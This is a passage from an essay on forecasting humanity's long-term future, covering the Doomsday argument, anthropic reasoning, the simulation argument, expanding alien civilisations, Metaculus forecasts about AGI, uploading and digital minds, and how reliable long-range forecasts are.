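Suppose the fraction of our species' total lifespan that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. There is then a 95 percent chance that it lies between 1/40 and 39/40, which means our future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as our past. For a species 200,000 years old, that is between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

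Gott's formula has a good record. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) reports that 40 of the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day he published the formula had closed, all within the limits it predicted. The formula was also right about 295 of 312 world leaders.

*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) argues that the formula succeeds partly because two mistakes offset each other. The formula treats every tenfold range of lifetimes as equally likely in advance, so that a new wall is as likely to last 10 to 100 million years as 10 to 100 years. It also ignores that long-lasting things are more likely to be around when somebody looks. The mistakes nearly cancel for long-running Broadway shows, but not for new ones. The formula gives a show that has run for four days a 97.5 percent chance of closing within another 156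 days, while two decades of records give 78 percent. There are no such records for intelligent species, so nobody can check whether the mistakes cancel for humanity.

The answer also depends on whether we count years or births. If we count years, the formula gives humanity a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending within a century, however dangerous that century's inventions are. If we count births, it implies that the present birth rate is unlikely to last more than 19,000 years. Olum points out that our past survival is little evidence about dangers our ancestors never faced, which seems the best reason not to rely on either figure.

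Even if the interval is right, it does not predict how the species ends. If everyone uploaded their minds in the year 10,000, *Homo sapiens* would be gone and Gott's prediction would be correct.

### Will humans fill the Galaxy?

Gott estimates that settling the whole Galaxy would multiply the human population by about a billion. Everyone alive today would then be in the first billionth of all humans, so he puts the chance of it at about one in a billion. He says anyone who expects a new technology to secure a far longer future should ask, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?" He answers that such beings will probably never be numerous.

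Gott is much more hopeful about a second planet, giving humanity a 50 percent chance of settling one. His reasoning is like that of a visitor who boards a random tram in a town where the trams are numbered from 1. She has a 50 percent chance of being on one of the lower-numbered half, so if hers is number 1, there is a 50 percent chance that the town has at least two. Gott treats Earth as tram number 1. His estimate uses no evidence about whether people could live on another planet, so it would be the same even if doctors proved that children could grow up healthy on Mars.

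### The Doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed a version that takes into account what else people know. Ćirković explains it in *Forecast for the Next Eon* with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You draw ball number 7 from one of them. If the odds were even before, they are now 100,000 to 1 that you chose the urn with ten balls.

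Now number people in order of birth. Suppose that humanity will total either 2 × 10^11 people, about twice as many as have lived so far, or 10^27, and that both seem equally likely. Your own number is about 10^11. If you are equally likely to be anyone who ever lives, your chance of having exactly that number is 1 in 2 × 10^11 if the total is small and 1 in 10^27 if it is large. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of those chances:

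P(small) ÷ P(large) = (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × [10^27 ÷ (2 × 10^11)] = 5 × 10^15.

Even someone who began 99.9999 percent sure of the large total would end up almost certain of the small one. At about 130 million births a year, humanity would reach the small total in less than 800 years.

Newberry replies that the argument implies an infinite average number of people. In Gott's version, a total ten times as large is a tenth as likely, so the average keeps growing as one includes larger totals, but very slowly. If the universe can support at most 10^54 lives, Newberry's largest estimate, the average is only about 10^13, a tenth of the number he expects if people never leave Earth.

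### The self-indication assumption

The Doomsday argument depends on treating yourself as a random member of everyone who ever exists, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. Many critics first apply the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers because they give you more chances to exist. In the example, your existence favours the large total by a factor of 10^27 ÷ (2 × 10^11), or 5 × 10^15. Your birth number then favours the small total by the same factor, so the odds return to where they started, as they would for any two totals.

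Olum defends the extra step with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Self-sampling alone makes heads 99 percent likely, but Olum thinks the probability is 50 percent. He compares God to an experimenter who picks subjects at random from a large pool, so being picked suggests that she needed a thousand. The 99 percent answer would be correct if she had promised to include you however the coin landed, but nobody was guaranteed to exist.

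He also describes a strange consequence of self-sampling, which is that our plans can seem to make a past event less likely. Suppose a nearby star may have exploded, and we resolve to settle space on a huge scale if it has. An explosion would then make us unusually early among all the humans who will ever live, so the Doomsday argument implies that it probably didn't happen.

Self-indication is awkward too, because it would let a "presumptuous philosopher" declare one theory of the universe a trillion times likelier than another, without doing any experiment, just because it implies a trillion times as many observers. Olum is willing to accept this, unless we should give less credence to theories that propose larger universes. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds the arguments for self-indication flawed or inconclusive, and *The Noonday Argument* (2021) argues that the Doomsday argument is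 just as presumptuous in the other direction.

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), Brewer, Lewis and Goodman propose a rule that takes into account both that someone with your exact memories exists and that you were selected from among all observers. The rule avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem but keeps the Doomsday shift toward smaller totals. They call this shift mild, which is true when the totals being compared differ by a factor of ten, but it is overwhelming when they are 2 × 10^11 and 10^27.

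Brewer and colleagues accept that their rule will mislead some people. Somebody born in Monaco who knew nothing about other countries could conclude that Monaco probably has more people than the United States. If the future is vast, everyone alive today is in that person's position. The researchers reply, correctly, that such bad luck is rare, but some people must be born early even if the future is vast.

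### Who counts?

Self-sampling needs a reference class, the group from which you treat yourself as a random draw. Olum changes his example so that tails produces ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. You know that you are human, but self-sampling still makes heads 99 percent likely if the reference class includes chimpanzees and 50 percent likely if it doesn't.

The same problem arises with uploads and AI systems. Radford Neal notes in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that even descendants with computers implanted in their brains might not belong to our class. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) counts machines as observers and suggests that a randomly chosen observer may be more likely to be artificial than biological. On that view, our having biological brains is evidence against a future in which most observers are artificial.

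The table shows how strongly self-sampling favours a total of 2 × 10^11 humans, with no digital minds, over three longer futures.

| Alternative future | If only embodied humans count | If digital minds count too |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 people live on Earth over a billion years, with no digital minds | 500,000 to 1 | 500,000 to 1 |
| Embodied humans stop at 2 × 10^11, but 10^30 digital minds live in the Solar System | No shift | 5 × 10^18 to 1 |
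| Both 10^17 people on Earth and 10^30 digital minds | 500,000 to 1 | 5 × 10^18 to 1 |

If only embodied humans count as observers, the argument is compatible with a vast digital future, but it is evidence against a long-lasting Earth reserve. The simplest way for the total number of embodied humans to stay small is for them to die out or upload. The argument also doesn't distinguish a future without machines from one full of unconscious machines, because unconscious machines aren't observers.

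Ćirković mentions another way the argument could hold without a disaster. If people stopped ageing and had only enough children to replace the dead, a few billion could live on Earth for a very long time with few births. This doesn't work if one counts moments of experience instead of people, as Bostrom has suggested, because longer lives contain more moments.

Some researchers don't see the choice of class as a problem. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) compares it to estimating populations from one's latitude, which works separately for every group one belongs to. Brewer and colleagues agree, and add that a broader class gives us a later birth number and so a more optimistic forecast for that class. This is reasonable for classes such as mammals, whose past members we can roughly count. But a forecast for all mammals doesn't help us predict the future of humans, and we have no count of conscious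 machines on which to base a forecast that includes them.

### Are we embodied on Earth at all?

Gott's question about why he isn't an intelligent machine has an unsettling possible answer, which is that he is. In 2003 Bostrom argued that an advanced civilisation could run detailed simulations of its ancestors, and that the people in them would believe they had bodies on Earth. Let f be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach this stage and N the average number of simulated histories that each of those runs. If each history contains about as many people as a real one, the simulated share of everyone with experiences like ours is

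f × N ÷ (f × N + 1).

If one civilisation in a hundred becomes able to simulate its ancestors and runs a million such simulations, 99.99 percent of people with experiences like ours would be simulated. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach this stage, almost none that reach it run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. He suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among them. The argument assumes that simulated people would be conscious. If computers can't support experience, anyone who has experiences isn't in such a simulation.

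The Doomsday argument assumes that we are embodied and early, but strictly speaking we know only that we seem to be. Suppose that in the future with 10^27 lives, one life in a million is a simulation of somebody from our era or earlier. That future would contain 10^21 people who seem to themselves to be early, and the argument would shift the odds towards the small total by a factor of 500,000 instead of 5 × 10^15.

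This makes a large digital future easier to believe in, but it doesn't reassure people who want to keep their physical bodies, because they may already be simulated. If we are simulated, we may also learn little about the universe outside the simulation by measuring the Sun and the galaxies. Caviola and Saad asked their experts to ignore digital minds made by anyone simulating our universe, and anyone forecasting Earth's future has to do much the same.

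### Expanding civilisations

Humanity also looks early in the history of the universe, since the universe is 13.8 billion years old and the smallest stars can shine for trillions of years. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, argue that evolution makes our early arrival more surprising. Suppose that producing a civilisation takes n "hard steps", each of which usually needs far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time T is then proportional to T^n. With six steps, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Most civilisations should therefore appear on long-lived planets, far in the future.

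Hanson and colleagues argue that the universe is filling up with civilisations that expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and prevent new ones from arising in the space they take. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared before the expanding ones reached it. Based on when humans appeared and the absence of visible aliens, Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. They also estimate that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

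If this is right, a civilisation from Earth would get less than 1 percent of the 20 billion galaxies it could physically reach. An Earth reserve would also face outsiders who had never agreed to it, around the time the brightening Sun becomes dangerous.

The model doesn't predict that our descendants will expand. Hanson and colleagues find that if we expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy, fewer than about 1 in 10,000 civilisations like ours can go on to expand. Self-indication counters the Doomsday argument against a vast future, but here it makes such a future less likely for us, because it favours a universe with many civilisations that stay small.

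Our early date has rival explanations. About three quarters of stars are red dwarfs, which are small and long-lived, yet we orbit a larger star. Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, calculates that the evidence disfavours mere luck by a factor of about 1,600, and suggests that the smallest stars don't produce observers. Most of the supposedly missing future civilisations would then never exist. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation requires ruling out small stars almost completely, although life there might follow a very different path from ours, for example on planets covered by ocean. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions whether the hard steps are needed, but doesn't claim to have disproved them.

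*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses a simpler model of expansion without hard steps. Under that model, self-sampling gives no way to tell a nearly empty universe from a nearly full one, while self-indication favours one that is about 63 percent full. Hanson's model is a good reason to consider alien neighbours when planning for a billion years, but it is little help in planning for the next million.

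### How far to move

Someone who can't decide between self-sampling and self-indication can average their answers. Suppose she trusts them equally and starts with even odds that the total number of people who ever live will be 2 × 10^11 or 10^27. The larger total has practically no chance under self-sampling and a 50 percent chance under self-indication, so the average is 25 percent. However extreme the Doomsday shift is, it can reduce her probability for the larger total by at most the fraction of her trust that she places in self-sampling, which here is half.

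The same average would roughly halve her estimate of the chance that embodied people keep Earth for a billion years. That is a substantial change, but a different guess about AI takeover or birth rates could easily change the estimate more.

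## What do forecasters predict, and how far can they be trusted?

Forecasters expect nearly everyone to still have a biological body in the mid-2030s, even if AI can do most human work by then. Few people have estimated the odds of this for the year 3000 or 12,000, and nobody has shown any skill at forecasting that far ahead. Anyone who wants a probability for the far future has to combine estimates for separate steps, and the result can be badly wrong if the steps depend on each other or if one is missing.

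### The next few decades

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events, earn points for accuracy, and can see the median forecast. Many of its questions are about the world five years after AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of work). In October 2026 the median forecast from about 1,900 people was that AGI would arrive in November 2030, so five years after AGI would be around late 2035. The table gives the exact wording of the questions.

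| Question on Metaculus | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* | 1.5% (49 forecasters, December 2024) | 4.5% (85, October 2026) |
| *Will mind uploading happen before AGI?* | 1% (89, November 2025) | 0.5% (92, October 2026) |
| *Five years after AGI, if there are digital people, what will be their population?* | – | 375,000 (35, July 2025) |
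| *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* | – | November 2073 (173, October 2025) |
| *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension treatment?* | 35% (49, January 2025) | 65% (88, November 2025) |
| *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* | – | 8.79 billion (41, October 2026) |
| *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* | – | 1% (168, October 2026) |
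| *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* | 1% (1,285, January 2025) | 1% (about 1,800, October 2025) |
| *Will humans have a sustainable off-world presence by 2100?* | 60% (539, October 2024) | 40% (626, November 2025) |
| *What will be the population living on Mars in 2050?* | – | 3 people (115, August 2025) |

A population of 8.79 billion is about what ordinary growth would produce by 2035. The typical forecaster therefore expects AGI to make little difference within five years to the number of people with bodies. Almost all of those people would live on Earth, since forecasters give a one in three chance that nobody will be on Mars in 2050.

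Forecasters disagree much more than the medians show. In December 2024, forecasts on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* ranged from 0.1 to 30 percent, with a median of 1.5 percent. The question stood at 1 percent in November 2025 and had risen to 4.5 percent less than a year later. Only nine more people had answered by then, so most of the rise probably came from forecasters changing their minds.

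Some of the answers are hard to believe. The forecast for digital people gives a 3.2 percent chance of more than 10^16 of them within five years of AGI. Even at 20 watts each, that many would need more power than all the sunlight reaching Earth provides.

Other forecasts are hard to reconcile. Forecasters gave radical life extension a 65 percent chance within five years of AGI, but Metaculus gave only a 58 percent chance that medicine would add 25 years to average lifespans by 2067. Different people answered the two questions, and the second may require proof that would take decades to collect. Still, the first forecast was at 35 percent on Metaculus in January 2025 and nearly doubled in ten months, although nobody had produced such a treatment.

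Metaculus forecasters expect a human brain to be emulated in 2073, about 50 years earlier than the neuroscientists' median of 2125. Their forecast is very uncertain, and its middle half runs from 2042 to 2207. If emulation happens by 2100, they expect at most about 94,000 people to upload in any five-year period, with a middle half of 649 to 17 million.

To extend this forecast further, suppose that 8.8 billion people have stopped ageing and having children, and that the same share of those still embodied uploads every five years. If 94,000 people upload in the first five years, Earth loses only 2 percent of its embodied people in 10,000 years. If 17 million do, Earth loses half of them in about 1,800 years. The forecast is therefore compatible both with uploading having little effect on Earth's embodied population and with it eventually leaving no embodied people on Earth. Only 52 people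 made the forecast, and they probably weren't considering such long periods.

### How many digital minds, and how soon?

Whether most minds will be embodied depends on how many digital minds people create. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025. The median estimates were a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 73 percent chance that someone will ever create one, and a 65 percent chance that this happens by 2100. Many participants allowed for a catastrophe happening first, so the odds of creating one should be higher if civilisation survives.

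The survey then asked how fast the combined welfare capacity of digital minds, meaning their capacity to benefit or suffer, would grow if the first one was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers were one year to match the welfare capacity of 1,000 humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. By those medians, if the first digital mind appeared in 2040, digital minds would have a hundred times the welfare capacity of 10 billion humans by 2050. The average answers were much longer. For a trillion humans, the average was about 500 years, even excluding people who answered "never".

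Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously. The seven professional forecasters in the sample gave a median probability of 15 percent for a digital mind by 2040, compared with about 50 percent for both AI experts and digital minds researchers. Seven is a small sample, but the gap is a good reason to treat the headline figures as the views of a sympathetic group.

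Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, counts AI systems that look like minds from the outside, leaving aside whether they are conscious. A system must show several, but not necessarily all, of these signs: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence.

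Shiller makes two estimates, one by adding up the likely demand for each use and the other from the expected supply of AI chips. Together they suggest that there could be hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the uncertainty covers several powers of ten. Robots would be a small minority. In the median case, most would be virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games.

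The number of people who want company limits demand for virtual friends, but not for automated office workers or characters in simulations. Shiller finds that these workers and characters contribute most to the expected total, because a few unlikely scenarios include enormous numbers of them.

If the estimate of billions is right, embodied humans could still be a large share of all minds in 2050, even if every system Shiller counts is conscious. On the survey's median answers, they could have 1 percent or less of total welfare capacity. Neither study gives any reason to think people would give up their bodies, since people can have many virtual friends and still live in physical bodies.

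### Questions that can't reward their forecasters

Someone who forecasts whether humans will live in bodies on Earth in 1,000 years can't be rewarded for being right unless medicine advances enough to keep her alive until then. She also won't get any feedback in the meantime, which forecasters need to improve.

Questions about extinction have a worse problem, because a forecaster gets the best score by entering the lowest number allowed, whatever she believes. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that humanity will die out before 2100. If she enters 10 percent and humanity survives, she scores worse than if she had entered 0.1 percent, and if humanity dies out, nobody gets a score.

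A Metaculus user made this argument half as a joke, but *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* suggests that some forecasters may take it seriously. The effect may be small, because few people care much about points they would receive in 2100. But it makes the 1 percent figure less reassuring, even though 1,800 forecasters contributed to it. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* says that Metaculus forecasts of extinction and other catastrophes seem to contradict each other.

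*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* describes the answers in one long-range tournament as closer to opinion polls than to predictions. The same seems true of any estimate for the year 12,000. Such estimates can still be useful because they show what informed people believe and let others challenge their reasons.

### The record over 10 and 25 years

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on how well people had forecast ten or more years ahead, and found it difficult to learn much from past forecasts. Some are easy to check, such as one from 1980 that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 3 percent too high. But another, from 1964, predicted that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and nobody can say whether it came true.

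Few of the old forecasters said how confident they were, and many studies seem to have had no plan for checking whether the forecasts came true. Muehlhauser also points out that a correct forecast shows little skill if it was easy. For example, anyone could have predicted in 2009 that the world would have more than 5 billion people in 2019.

The best direct test of long-range forecasting is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chances that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers chose topics where change is rare and gradual, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. By 2022 they could score the forecasts.

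Specialists made more accurate forecasts than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. On topics where specialists had no advantage at short range, accuracy fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and that the forecasters had little time to think. The results suggest that some people can forecast some slow changes 25 years ahead, but the year 12,000 is about 400 times as far away.

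Embodied life on Earth has changed even more slowly than national borders. A prediction that humans would go on living in bodies on Earth would have been right at any time in the past 300,000 years. But that record is weak evidence of what people will do when they have an alternative, because they have never had one.

Tetlock and colleagues also describe a common error in judging risks that add up over time. Many people estimate the risk for the first few years and barely raise it for longer periods. For example, someone might give embodied life on Earth a 95 percent chance of lasting a century and a 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Those estimates are consistent only if the risk per century falls sharply after the first century. If it stayed at 5 percent, the chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 0.6 percent.

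AI has recently caught up with the best human forecasters, but only on short-range questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. It also reports that "superforecasters", the people with the best records, could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days away.

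One advantage of AI forecasters is that developers can show them only the information available on some past date, then score their forecasts of what happened next. This might eventually help with longer periods. For example, testing a model trained on nothing written after 1900 could show how much of the year 2000 was predictable. But that test would cover only a century, and it wouldn't show whether the same methods work after transformative AI.

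### Will other fields surprise forecasters as AI has?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier predictions. Superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Forecasters' biggest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, and in November a mathematician working with AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had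 also predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September.

Todd's review gives some reason to doubt that uploading and space settlements will come much sooner than forecasters say, because most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Forecasters were most surprised where AI could make progress by computing and somebody could check the answer quickly. They also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

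Progress in neuroscience depends partly on computing and partly on slow experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that emulating a human brain would take 100 years at the pace neuroscientists expected in 2024, and that AI could speed up 70 years of that work tenfold but couldn't speed up the other 30 years, which are experiments. Emulation would then take 37 years. If AI also doubled the pace of experiments, it would take 22 years, including 15 years of experiments that would take that long however fast the AI could think.

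Spaceflight forecasts have lately moved the other way. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a sustainable off-world presence by 2100 at 60 percent in October 2024. Over the following year their forecast fell to 40 percent, while AI progressed faster than expected. The 2016 question *Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?* stood at 0.1 percent in November 2025, with about 4,400 forecasters. These forecasts may be too pessimistic about the second half of the century if robots start building rockets and habitats without people. So far, there is little sign that forecasters have underestimated progress in spaceflight as they did in mathematics.

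The order in which these technologies arrive could permanently affect the far future, while a few decades either way would hardly matter. If computing keeps exceeding expectations by more than laboratory science and spaceflight do, superintelligence will probably come well before uploading or large space habitats. The forecast of a 0.5 percent chance of uploading before AGI also suggests this order. People would then have to decide what to let AI systems do while almost everyone still lived in a body on Earth, without a backup or anywhere else to live.

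### Building a forecast from steps

When nobody can forecast an outcome directly, it helps to break it into steps and estimate each one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI that does this. A user asked it for the chance that the US rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. The AI listed what would have to go right, including a way to stop more than 200 viruses and millions of people willing to use it, and answered 7 percent.

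The same method works for the question of whether some people will still live in bodies on Earth in 10,000 years. Three things have to be true:

P(yes) = P(humanity survives) × P(Earth stays livable, if humanity survives) × P(some embodied community lasts, if both are true).

Multiplying 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 gives 61 percent. To estimate the probability that most minds will be embodied, we replace the last step with a much less likely one. If we give that step a probability of 0.3, the result is 20 percent. All the numbers in the table are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own, as Newberry invites them to do with his model of future population.

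| Question and forecaster | Humanity survives | Earth stays livable | Last step | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people embodied on Earth | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 61% |
| The same, for a pessimist | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 21% |
| The same, for an optimist | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 88% |
| Most minds embodied | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 20% |

The pessimist and the optimist don't disagree greatly about any single step, yet one ends up four times as confident as the other. A 20 percent risk of extinction is well above the 3.8 percent that follows from Greenblatt's figures and a 15 percent chance of takeover, but it has to cover every cause for 10,000 years. If Metaculus's 1 percent risk before 2100 continued at the same rate, humanity would have about a 26 percent chance of surviving that long. An 80 percent chance of survival therefore assumes that the risk falls steeply.

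### Steps that depend on each other

Each number in the chain has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier steps went well. An AI that cared enough about people to keep them alive would probably also leave them air and sunlight, so a livable Earth is more likely in futures where people survive than across all futures.

Dependence can also lower the answer. Earth might stay livable because industry has moved into space, where digital minds would have far more energy. In those futures most minds are less likely to be embodied, so someone who chose 0.3 without considering why Earth was livable may have gone too high.

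Suppose a forecaster separately estimates a 20 percent chance of something that would kill everyone, a 15 percent chance of industry that would ruin Earth, and a 10 percent chance of pressure that would make the last embodied communities give up their bodies. The chance of avoiding all three could be anywhere from 55 to 80 percent, depending on how the dangers overlap. It is 55 percent if no two ever occur together, 61 percent if they are independent, and 80 percent if they overlap as much as possible, perhaps because an indifferent AI would be behind all of them.

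### Paths that the forecaster left out

The AI that forecast the rate of colds called the goal an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". This assessment excludes transformative AI, which may be the most likely way to reach the goal. A forecast that reasons step by step can seem thorough and still omit what actually happens.

The estimate leaves out some ways the answer could be no. Aliens might arrive, the guard of an Earth reserve might turn on its residents, or something might happen that nobody has thought of. Adding five such dangers, each with a 5 percent chance, would lower the estimate from 61 percent to 47 percent. But adding steps can also make an estimate too low, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Few people can tell whether a step 5,000 years away should get 90 percent or 99 percent, yet ten steps at 90 percent each give a combined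 chance of 35 percent, while ten at 99 percent give 90 percent.

The original chain also leaves out some paths to a yes. Uploaded people might return to bodies after Earth had been empty for centuries, survivors might live in shelters on a ruined planet, or AI systems might recreate humans from stored genetic data. If one in ten of the futures that fail the original chain reached a yes in one of these ways, the 61 percent would rise to 65. With both corrections the answer is 53 percent, but the corrections are as much guesswork as the original numbers.
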